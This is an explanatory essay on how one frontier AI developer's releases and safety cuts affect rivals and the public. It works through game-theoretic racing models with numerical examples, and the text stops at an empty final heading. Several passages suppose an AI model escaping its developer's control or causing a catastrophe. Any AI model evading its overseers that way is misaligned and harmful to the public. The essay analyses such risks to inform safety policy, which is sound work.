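# How One AI Developer's Releases and Cost Cuts Affect Its Rivals and the Public

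## What harm can one AI developer's decision do to others?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train some of the most capable AI models in existence. They compete for many of the same customers, so a decision by one affects the others. A stronger model draws customers away from older ones. Skipping a safety test gets a product out sooner, and if the product then does damage, much of it may fall on people who never bought it. Effects like these are called competitive externalities, meaning harms or benefits to rivals or the public for which the developer neither pays nor is paid.

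This question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. The heads of several rival companies backed the idea, but critics answered that government intervention might mostly protect the profits of the leading companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe an obstacle within the industry: a company may be unwilling to hold back because it expects a rival to carry on. How much that matters depends on how the rival's progress affects everyone else, since much of the harm companies do to each other is ordinary competition.

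### Lost sales and real harm

An externality arises when a decision affects people who take no part in it and the price leaves that effect out. The standard case is pollution, which Helbling uses in *Externalities*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund. A factory owner counts wages and fuel but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the private cost of production is lower than the cost to society, and the factory produces too much. Research can instead benefit others, who use the knowledge it produces without paying, so companies do too little of it.

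Losing customers to a competitor looks like the same thing, and mostly isn't. *A Tale of Two Externalities* has a homely example. When a Burger King opens in town, McDonald's earns less, but it can make exactly as many burgers as before. A winery downwind of a polluter is worse off in a different way: from the same grapes and the same labour it now gets less wine. Economists call the burger case a pecuniary externality, an effect that works only through prices and sales. It is mostly a transfer. If an AI developer has to knock $10 million off its bills to keep customers from leaving, the customers are $10 million better off. (There are exceptions, mainly where markets are incomplete or companies cannot borrow freely. And a developer that answers lost sales by testing less has turned a transfer into something else.)

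Transfers can still distort what companies do. Suppose a slightly better model would earn its developer 10, of which 9 now goes to a rival. The developer will spend up to 10 to build it, although the industry gains only 1. The other 9 is called business stealing, the part of a developer's gain from moving first that comes from its rivals and adds nothing to the total. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on that year's economics prize, explains how Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt weighed this against a force that makes companies invest too little. Later inventors build on earlier inventions, so an invention stays useful after its maker has stopped profiting from it. Either force can be stronger, depending on the market and the period.

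Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed when business stealing wastes resources. In their model, each firm pays a fixed cost to enter a market, and the firms already there then sell less. A new firm's value to society is its profit minus the value lost when the others cut output. The value lost on each unit is its price minus the cost of making it. Too many firms enter when the price is above that cost, but not when the two are equal. In one example, seven firms enter when three would be best. If customers value variety, however, too few firms can enter instead.

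Frontier AI seems to have both features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can recover that cost only by charging more than it costs to run the model. The models also differ, and customers benefit from the choice. So the theory alone does not settle whether it is wasteful for several companies to train similar models.

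A disaster, such as an AI model bringing down a power grid or escaping its developer's control, causes losses with no matching gain, whereas a customer lost by one developer is gained by another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The model leaves out any further losses to the rest of society.

Models of this kind measure the danger as a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent. The total is less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no disaster has already occurred. A developer that raises the hazard also raises it for its rivals and for bystanders, and it isn't charged for the risk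 it imposes on them.

### Four moves that are easy to confuse

People tend to use "racing" for several decisions that affect others quite differently. A capability release puts a stronger model on the market. A safety spending cut reduces testing or safety work. A safety cost cut is a technical advance that makes a given level of safety cheaper to reach. A price cut lowers what customers pay to use a model.

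| Move | The developer | Its rivals | Its customers | Bystanders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability release | Gains sales, perhaps a lead | Lose sales, though some knowledge may pass to them | Get a better model | Bear any new risk of accident or misuse; share in wider benefits such as new medicines |
| Safety spending cut | Saves money and time | Lose sales to the earlier product; share any added risk of disaster | Get the model sooner, but less tested | Bear more risk and get little for it |
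| Safety cost cut | Gets the same safety for less | Lose some sales, or gain if they can copy the method | Get a safer or cheaper model | Gain, unless the developer uses the saving to take more risk |
| Price cut | Wins customers, earns less on each | Lose sales or have to match the price | Pay less | Feel little directly, unless heavier use brings more misuse |

The two safety moves are the easiest to mix up, since both can show up as a smaller safety budget. An outsider who learns that a developer has halved its testing bill cannot tell from that alone whether it runs half the tests or runs all of them at half the price. The public should fear a cut in testing but welcome cheaper tests, with some reservation because cheaper safety can lead to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

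A developer can also make several moves at once. One that skips a month of tests to launch a month early makes both a safety spending cut and a capability release. Its rivals will complain about the launch because it takes customers from them, but the danger to the public comes from the skipped tests.

The safety spending cut also puts the most pressure on rivals to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company reduces safety testing to deploy faster, which improves its expected market position and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own testing to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same market positions as before, but all of them spend less on safety than they would like.

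### Why developers bear only part of the harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired with guidance from more than 100 experts, argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. It gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the product's development costs, which economists call a market failure.

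Competition makes the problem worse, on their account, because a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Liability law could in principle make the developer pay for the harm, but it is unclear how far it does so in practice. A harm may be hard to trace to a single design choice, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

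That argument does not apply to every kind of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should push companies to invest in preventing many types of accident. A business will pay for a coding assistant that doesn't delete its database, for example. The same paper argues that developers neglect research into catastrophic tail risks (improbable but enormous disasters), and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Both claims can be true because customers will pay to avoid harm to themselves but have much less reason to pay to protect strangers.

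### A worked example

In this example, two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to run a full set of safety tests before releasing a model. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. If both test, each earns 6. If only one skips testing, it earns 8 and its rival earns 2. If both skip, each earns 4. Each developer that skips testing causes 3 units of harm to the public.

| | B tests | B skips |
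| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | A earns 6, B earns 6, public loses 0 | A earns 2, B earns 8, public loses 3 |
| **A skips** | A earns 8, B earns 2, public loses 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4, public loses 6 |

If developers A and B are both testing and A then skips it, A gains 2, B loses 4, and the public loses 3. A's decision therefore causes a combined loss of 7 for others.

Society loses less than the full 7, because A gains 2 of the 4 that B loses. That transfer is business stealing. The example leaves out what happened to B's other 2. If customers received them through lower prices, society loses 3 on balance. If they were wasted, for example because B scrapped half-finished work to rush out something else, society loses 5. Both totals include the public's loss of 3.

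If A expects B to test, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If A expects B to skip, A earns 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. So A skips whatever it expects B to do, and B, facing the same payoffs, skips too. Each earns 4 when both could have earned 6, and the public loses 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had defected. It is also the simplest version of a race to the bottom, an outcome in which every developer takes more risk than all of them would jointly choose, because each fears the others will.

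Both players skipping is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither can gain by changing just their own choice.

Suppose insurers charge an extra 3 to a developer that skips tests its rival is running, but charge nothing extra when neither tests, because they then have no standard to apply. A developer that skips alone now earns 5 instead of 8, and the other payoffs stay the same. If A expects B to test, A tests, because testing earns 6 and skipping earns 5. If A expects B to skip, A still skips, because skipping earns 4 and testing earns 2. There are now two Nash equilibria, one where both test and one where both skip, so the game has become a coordination game, of the kind called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both developers can keep testing even if neither cares about the public, but each has to be fairly confident that the other will test. With these payoffs,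 A does better by testing only if it thinks the chance that B will test is above two in three.

### Which game are developers in?

Much of the argument about AI competition is about that one number. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer skips its tests even when it is certain that its rival will run them, so reassurance doesn't help and the payoffs have to change. In a coordination game, a developer prefers to run its tests if its rival does, so reassurance may be enough.

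It is easy to write a scenario that produces a dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, includes one about an invented company, NovaMind, that is preparing software to run power grids and logistics. A competitor is weeks from releasing something similar, and regulators will probably standardise on whichever system catches on first. For the NovaMind executive, the best result is to rush while the rival delays, the worst is to delay while the rival rushes, and both delaying is acceptable. The executive therefore rushes, because the scenario assumes that an early lead locks in the market.

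*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes the ranking for a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It argues that such a race is so dangerous that each side would prefer mutual restraint even to winning, and would race only if the other did. That makes it a trust dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe advocates of racing as having a prisoner's dilemma in mind. They reject that picture, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. Both works are mainly about governments, and it isn't obvious that their arguments apply to companies. A company deciding whether to spend another month on tests is usually weighing market share, and may well think its own product adds little danger.

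In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI companies, the size of the danger determines which game the companies are playing. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or rises as that firm's lead over the threshold grows. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but pacing, meaning lasting joint restraint, is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, as in the coordination game. When the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

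*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes that the disaster falls on all the players, unlike pollution, which a polluter can leave to others, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because the risk enters every player's payoff in the same way, it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so making the catastrophe larger doesn't deter anyone. The disagreement probably depends on whether a developer makes itself safer by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader makes itself safer by waiting, since the hazard depends on whichever firm is further ahead. A developer convinced that its rival will release the dangerous model regardless has no such reason to wait.

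## Why does a prize for being first reduce spending on safety?

Safety work uses time and money that a developer could put into finishing sooner. A delay of a few weeks does little harm if customers can easily switch to a better product later, but it can lose a developer nearly all its potential sales if the first to release keeps most of the market. Economists call the extra market share or profit that goes to whoever releases first a first-mover advantage. The larger this advantage is, the more a developer gives up by delaying a release to do safety work.

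*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first formal models of the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only one can win.

### Capability minus safety

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which it cannot change. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

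A less capable team can win by taking more risk. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7. A rival with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4 scores 0.8, so it wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, the value a team loses when another wins. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e = 0, and when e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

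A company can have high enmity for purely financial reasons, without hating its rivals. If losing the race would bankrupt it, its shareholders lose about as much from a rival's success as from a disaster that destroys the whole industry. A company that could do well in second place has lower enmity.

### How a follower sets the leader's safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, because it must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. The follower's payoff is just under s − Δ if it wins this way and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where s is the chance that the leader's AI works and 1 − e is the value to the follower of a rival's success.

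The follower therefore does not try to overtake the leader as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5. The follower would do so, because overtaking would be worth nearly 0.5 to it and staying behind only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The leader would have to cut its own safety to get back in front, and the follower could respond with another cut. The cuts stop when the leader reaches 0.5. The follower would then need a safety level of 0.2 to draw level, and staying behind is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

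If the follower improves and narrows the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The table gives the results for several leads, all with an enmity of 0.6.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
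| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the follower gets better at its work, and the leader responds by taking fewer precautions. This raises the public's risk from 50 to 83 percent, even though the follower still loses the race. A regulator that inspects each developer's safety record separately could easily miss this competitive externality, since the follower has done nothing unsafe.

The follower also lowers its own expected payoff, from 0.2 to 0.07, as it closes the gap. To exceed 0.2, it would have to overtake the leader and get more than 0.12 ahead, since a lead of 0.12 gives a safety level, and so a payoff, of 0.2. A team that starts 0.3 behind would need to gain more than 0.42. These are only comparisons between different cases in the model, because luck sets the teams' capabilities. But a real developer chooses whether to try to catch up, and might well try in the hope of a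 large lead.

The size of the disaster also matters. Payoffs run on a scale from disaster to success, so enmity measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster. If the disaster becomes twice as bad relative to winning, and losing is as bad as before, enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A leader with a lead of 0.3 then takes full precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite result, probably because a follower in that older model can overtake only by making a disaster more likely.

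### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams with less information. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 10, the average capability gap between two teams is more than 3, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

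In a third case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weaker teams then take more risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. With µ = 1 and e = 0.6, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster, which are for a hypothetical race and are not estimates for the AI industry.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No one's capability | 17% | 67% |
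| Only its own | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 48% | 72% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on the enmity and on µ. When teams can see each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader can take almost no precautions without losing its lead.

This result made the paper well known, but it rests on a strong assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states competing for a dangerous military technology, with luck also affecting who wins. When the states learn each other's capabilities, both compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they are nearly level. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge unless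 small leads were very likely to decide the race.

So the harm from information seems to depend on how decisive a small lead is. Frontier developers repeatedly overtake one another with new models, and several have large numbers of customers at the same time. That looks more like a race with a good deal of luck than one decided by a small lead, although a developer that expected the first very powerful system to settle the contest permanently would consider a small lead decisive.

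### Are more competitors more dangerous?

In the older model, more teams usually means more risk, as the table suggests. The reason is clearest in the no-information case. The benefit of cutting safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, but a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of precautions. More teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With µ = 6 and e = 0.6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.4 percent to 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

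Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found nearly the opposite, that recklessness is highest with two competitors and falls as more join. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the least restricted technology. A player that is more careful than its riskiest rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival. All the players end up equally reckless, even if some of them care much less about winning.

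What distinguishes the two models is whose precautions count. In the older one, a team's lack of precautions does damage only if that team wins. In Polborn's, the riskiest player can cause a catastrophe whether or not it would have won, so having more rivals doesn't dilute the danger it creates for itself. More rivals do dilute the reward. When everyone is level, the gain from a slightly stronger technology is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. (Polborn assumes that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.)

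It's hard to say which assumption fits AI better. The first fits if the danger comes from one very powerful system that the winner builds, and the second fits if any company's model could help someone start a pandemic.

In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe also depends heavily on how much a player gains from being slightly ahead. In one example with two players, each values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. His formula gives a chance of catastrophe of about 7 percent under the safest equilibrium. If the contest becomes ten times as sensitive to differences in strength, that chance rises to about 42 percent, even though the players fear catastrophe just as much as before. The model also always has a worse equilibrium in which no player shows any restraint.

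### Dividing money between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety slows it down but lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster, which the paper calls doom.

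If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. The added danger comes entirely from dividing the resources among more competitors. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, explains that each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. A likely reason is that a firm's safety spending protects its prize only if it wins, and one firm among ten wins less often than one of two.

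In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for firms until their number exceeds a critical market size. Beyond that size, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a disaster is worth −20 to every firm. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, building AGI first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If crowding has pushed the chance up to 40 percent, building it first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and letting an equally careless rival build it is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. At that risk, every firm would be best off if nobody built it, which is worth 0, but a firm that is sure somebody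 will build it would still rather be first.

This could help explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to develop it. They may believe the warnings. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that the regulation they call for can serve a company's own interests, because common rules reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals. There is little outside evidence that leaders think this way, since a leader who wanted to look responsible, or to burden smaller competitors, would make the same speeches.

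In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk changes direction at the same critical market size. With few firms, more money per firm can make AGI safer because each can afford to spend on safety as well as speed, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A plausible explanation is that a firm with a prize worth protecting spends some of its extra money on protecting it, while a firm that expects a bad outcome whoever wins mostly wants to win.

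If that is right, even a well-designed limit on computing power could backfire in an industry with three or four developers, though it could work well in one with twenty. The limit would still delay AGI in both cases, which may be valuable in itself if others can use the time. The economists also consider firms that commit to going slower, which can lead their rivals to slow down too.

### When the risk falls only on the developer

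The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that a close contest would make developers accept more risk even if the risk fell only on themselves. If he is right, developers in these models would skip some precautions even without the externality that all of the models include, which is that a disaster hurts everyone.

Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how much a little more investment raises a competitor's chance of winning if the rival's investment stays the same. In a pure lottery there is no pressure, because effort doesn't affect who wins. There is also very little when one side is far ahead, because neither side can change the result. The pressure is greatest when the two are nearly even and effort decides the winner.

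Suppose two evenly matched developers are competing for a prize of 10. Cutting corners on safety costs a developer 2 in expected damage to its own equipment and harms nobody else. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. If only one cuts corners, it is certain to win and ends up with 8, while the other gets 0. If both cut corners, each has an even chance and ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so they both end up with 3 when they could have had 5. If one were so far ahead that it would win regardless, neither would have any reason to cut corners.

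The externality here is business stealing, not the damage. Anything that raises one developer's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, which leads both to invest too much in winning.

Making developers pay for every harm they cause, if a government could manage it, would remove only one of the two reasons they take too much risk. A developer in a close race would still take more risk than one with a comfortable lead. If developers paid for all the damage, it seems that nobody else would need to worry about this extra risk, since the loss would be theirs and customers might even get the product sooner. Dafoe accepts that harm to others can make the problem much worse.

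The argument that a prize for being first reduces spending on safety doesn't apply to the reliability that customers pay for, because reliability helps a developer win. Dafoe suggests using the word "safety" only for precautions that do nothing for performance. A developer is tempted to cut these precautions when the race is close.

### What a single decision leaves out

In both main models, each competitor chooses only once, which is why Fudenberg and Koh describe them as static games. A real developer can test for another month, watch whether its rival releases anything, and then change its plans. A developer in these models has to guess what the others will do and can't change its choice afterward.

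More information about a rival can also make everyone safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends once the danger outweighs the profit from going further, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. The claim that information is dangerous concerns a different kind of knowledge, since learning that a rival is nearly as capable gives a developer a reason to hurry.

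The one-shot models also assume that the race ends for good once one team wins. Frontier developers earn money from each model they release, use some of it to train the next one, and can lose the lead and regain it within months. A developer that falls behind loses some sales but can still catch up. The one-shot models will exaggerate the pressure to cut corners on safety if AI competition continues like this, but perhaps not if one system eventually gives its owner a lead that nobody can close.

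The models' numerical results depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as enmity between developers or how much speed a developer gains by dropping a given precaution. The models can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but estimating the size of the effect in anything like the actual industry requires a calibrated model such as Gan's.

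## How much of the harm from one developer's speed falls on others?

Suppose one disaster would ruin three AI companies of equal value. If one of them speeds up and makes that disaster slightly more likely, it bears a third of the added expected loss to the industry, and its two rivals bear the rest. Counting the public's losses makes the company's share smaller. If the public stood to lose as much as the three companies together, the company would bear a sixth of the total.

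This shows how the harm is divided, but the amount of harm depends on how much faster companies go because others bear most of the risk. Companies also speed up to take business from each other. Gan's model separates these two reasons and puts numbers on both. The numbers come from calibration, which means choosing a model's inputs so that its results match certain targets. They describe a scenario and are not estimates of the risk from any actual company.

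### Speed and safety in the model

The model covers a takeoff, a period in which AI does more and more of AI research, so progress accelerates. The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) doubles every six months whatever the lab does. At full speed, a lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. In the main version of the model, the safety share is fixed, and a lab chooses only how much compute goes to capability research.

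Halving the share of compute that a lab spends on research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22. The delay is this short because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

Safety knowledge builds up with time. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share removes about 64 percent of the hazard at every later stage, so a lab that reaches a stage later is better prepared for it. But delay also adds danger, because part of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use and accumulates every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan assumes that each part makes up half of the total hazard at full speed.

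Gan calls the net benefit of waiting the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff. A V of 1 percent means that a month's delay lowers this sum by 0.01. When the labs put half their compute into research, the extra knowledge from a month's delay lowers the sum by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, which leaves a V of 8.3 percent after rounding. If all three labs waited a month at that point, their chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 25 percent to about 27 percent.

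V shrinks as the labs slow down, because they have learned more and have less danger left to remove. Their speed therefore depends on how small V has to get before they refuse to wait any longer.

### When does a lab accept another month of delay?

A disaster at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. If there is no disaster, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize, which Gan sets at three times the value of one lab's business. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance, while a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance.

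If a lab's business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, each of three equally matched labs can expect a payoff of 1 + 3/3 = 2 if there is no disaster. If one lab waits a month while its rivals carry on, its expected payoff falls by 0.25 percent because money that comes later is worth less. Its chance of winning also falls from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected payoff by another 0.05, or 2.5 percent. The total loss is 2.75 percent.

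In return, the delay makes a disaster less likely. The lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the cumulative hazard by V/3 and raises its expected payoff by about the same percentage. It therefore waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or V is at least 8.25 percent.

The general version needs four more symbols:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving money a month later.
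- κ is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start improves the odds. Each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08 when κ = 0.075.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It has nothing to do with circles.

When all the labs are level, a month's delay by one of them lowers the cumulative hazard by V/N. It costs r in discounting, and it reduces the lab's chance of winning by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N. Since the prize makes up only a share π of the lab's expected payoff, that payoff falls by κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

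V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lead to a different decision. All the labs would wait together, so the cumulative hazard would fall by the whole of V and nobody's odds of winning would change. The only cost would be discounting, and the labs would accept the delay if

V ≥ r.

Gan calls the right-hand side of each condition a hurdle. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.25 percent under the common rule and about 8.3 percent for a racing lab, or 33 times as high. The racing hurdle is the sum of three parts: 0.25 percentage points from discounting, 0.50 points from the hazard that a lab imposes on its rivals and doesn't count, which is (N − 1)r, and 7.5 points from business stealing, which is κ(N − 1)π.

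A lab that waits loses 0.05 and its two rivals gain 0.05 between them, so the loss is a transfer. But in this model the labs create most of the danger by trying to win that transfer, so a regulator could not dismiss it as ordinary competition.

### What racing adds to the risk

The table shows the scenario's outcomes with both forces, only one, or neither. The 37 months in the second row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

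| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize contest only; each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only; no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

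Racing raises the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points, from 6 to 75 percent. The share due to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, and this second step closes only 39 percent of the gap.

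The contest to be first and the lab's neglect of harm to others multiply each other's effects. A lab gains 2.75 percent from arriving a month earlier, 0.25 from discounting and 2.5 from better odds of winning. Because it counts only a third of the hazard, it demands three times as much in return for waiting, or 8.25 percent. Without the contest it would demand 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent, and if it counted all its hazard it would demand 2.75 percent. Removing either force therefore helps a lot, and the one removed first gets credit for the part of the gap they produce together. Averaging over the two orders of removal, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

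The same problem affects the split of the hurdle. The 7.5 percent for business stealing includes the tripling. If the labs first had to count all their hazard, the hurdle would fall by 5.5 percentage points, and business stealing would account for only 2.5 points of what was left. Uncounted hazard therefore matters more than the figure of 0.50 suggests.

A research share of 0.06 percent still allows some research, because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months each lab has nearly 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a full-speed lab devotes to research on the first day. Investors would be unlikely to keep paying for chips at that rate during almost six years of deliberate delay, and if they didn't, the takeoff would last longer.

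Few governments could impose such a delay. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes several ways to slow American developers. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted, so the United States could gain roughly a year by acting alone. When Gan allows the common rule to delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of disaster is 47 percent, well below 75 percent but far above 6 percent. The rule also has to bind every lab, since one lab that slows down alone achieves much less.

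### Adding or removing a competitor

The hurdle rises with the number of labs because each lab counts a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The table holds the prize at three times the value of one lab's business. Its last column uses Gan's alternative assumption, explained below.

| Number of labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster | Hurdle if each lab's hazard is fixed (% a month) |
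| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0 |

With four labs, capability research takes everything except the 5 percent reserved for safety, leaving nothing for customers. A real company that did this would soon run out of money. The labs do it because their payoffs don't include revenue from customers during the takeoff, so this result is better read as a sign of strong pressure than as a description of what companies would do.

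The main version also assumes that adding a lab does not change the industry's total hazard if all labs go at the same speed. With three labs, each contributes a third of the hazard, and with four, each contributes a quarter. This isolates the effect of competition, but it means every existing lab becomes less dangerous when a new one opens.

Gan therefore also tries holding constant the hazard each lab creates at a given speed. A lab then counts the same fraction of that hazard however many rivals it has, while the prize is spread among more contestants. The hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls, so each lab may race less hard as more join. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a disaster. Polborn's answer was more hopeful, partly because only the most reckless player mattered in that model, whereas every lab adds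 to the risk in Gan's.

With a single lab, the racing condition becomes V ≥ r, the same as the common rule, because a monopolist has no rivals to take business from and bears the industry's whole loss. This result is not enough to justify letting AI companies merge, because the model has no prices and so cannot show what customers would lose to a monopoly. A monopolist would also have no more reason than three competitors to count the harm to the public.

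### Where the inputs come from

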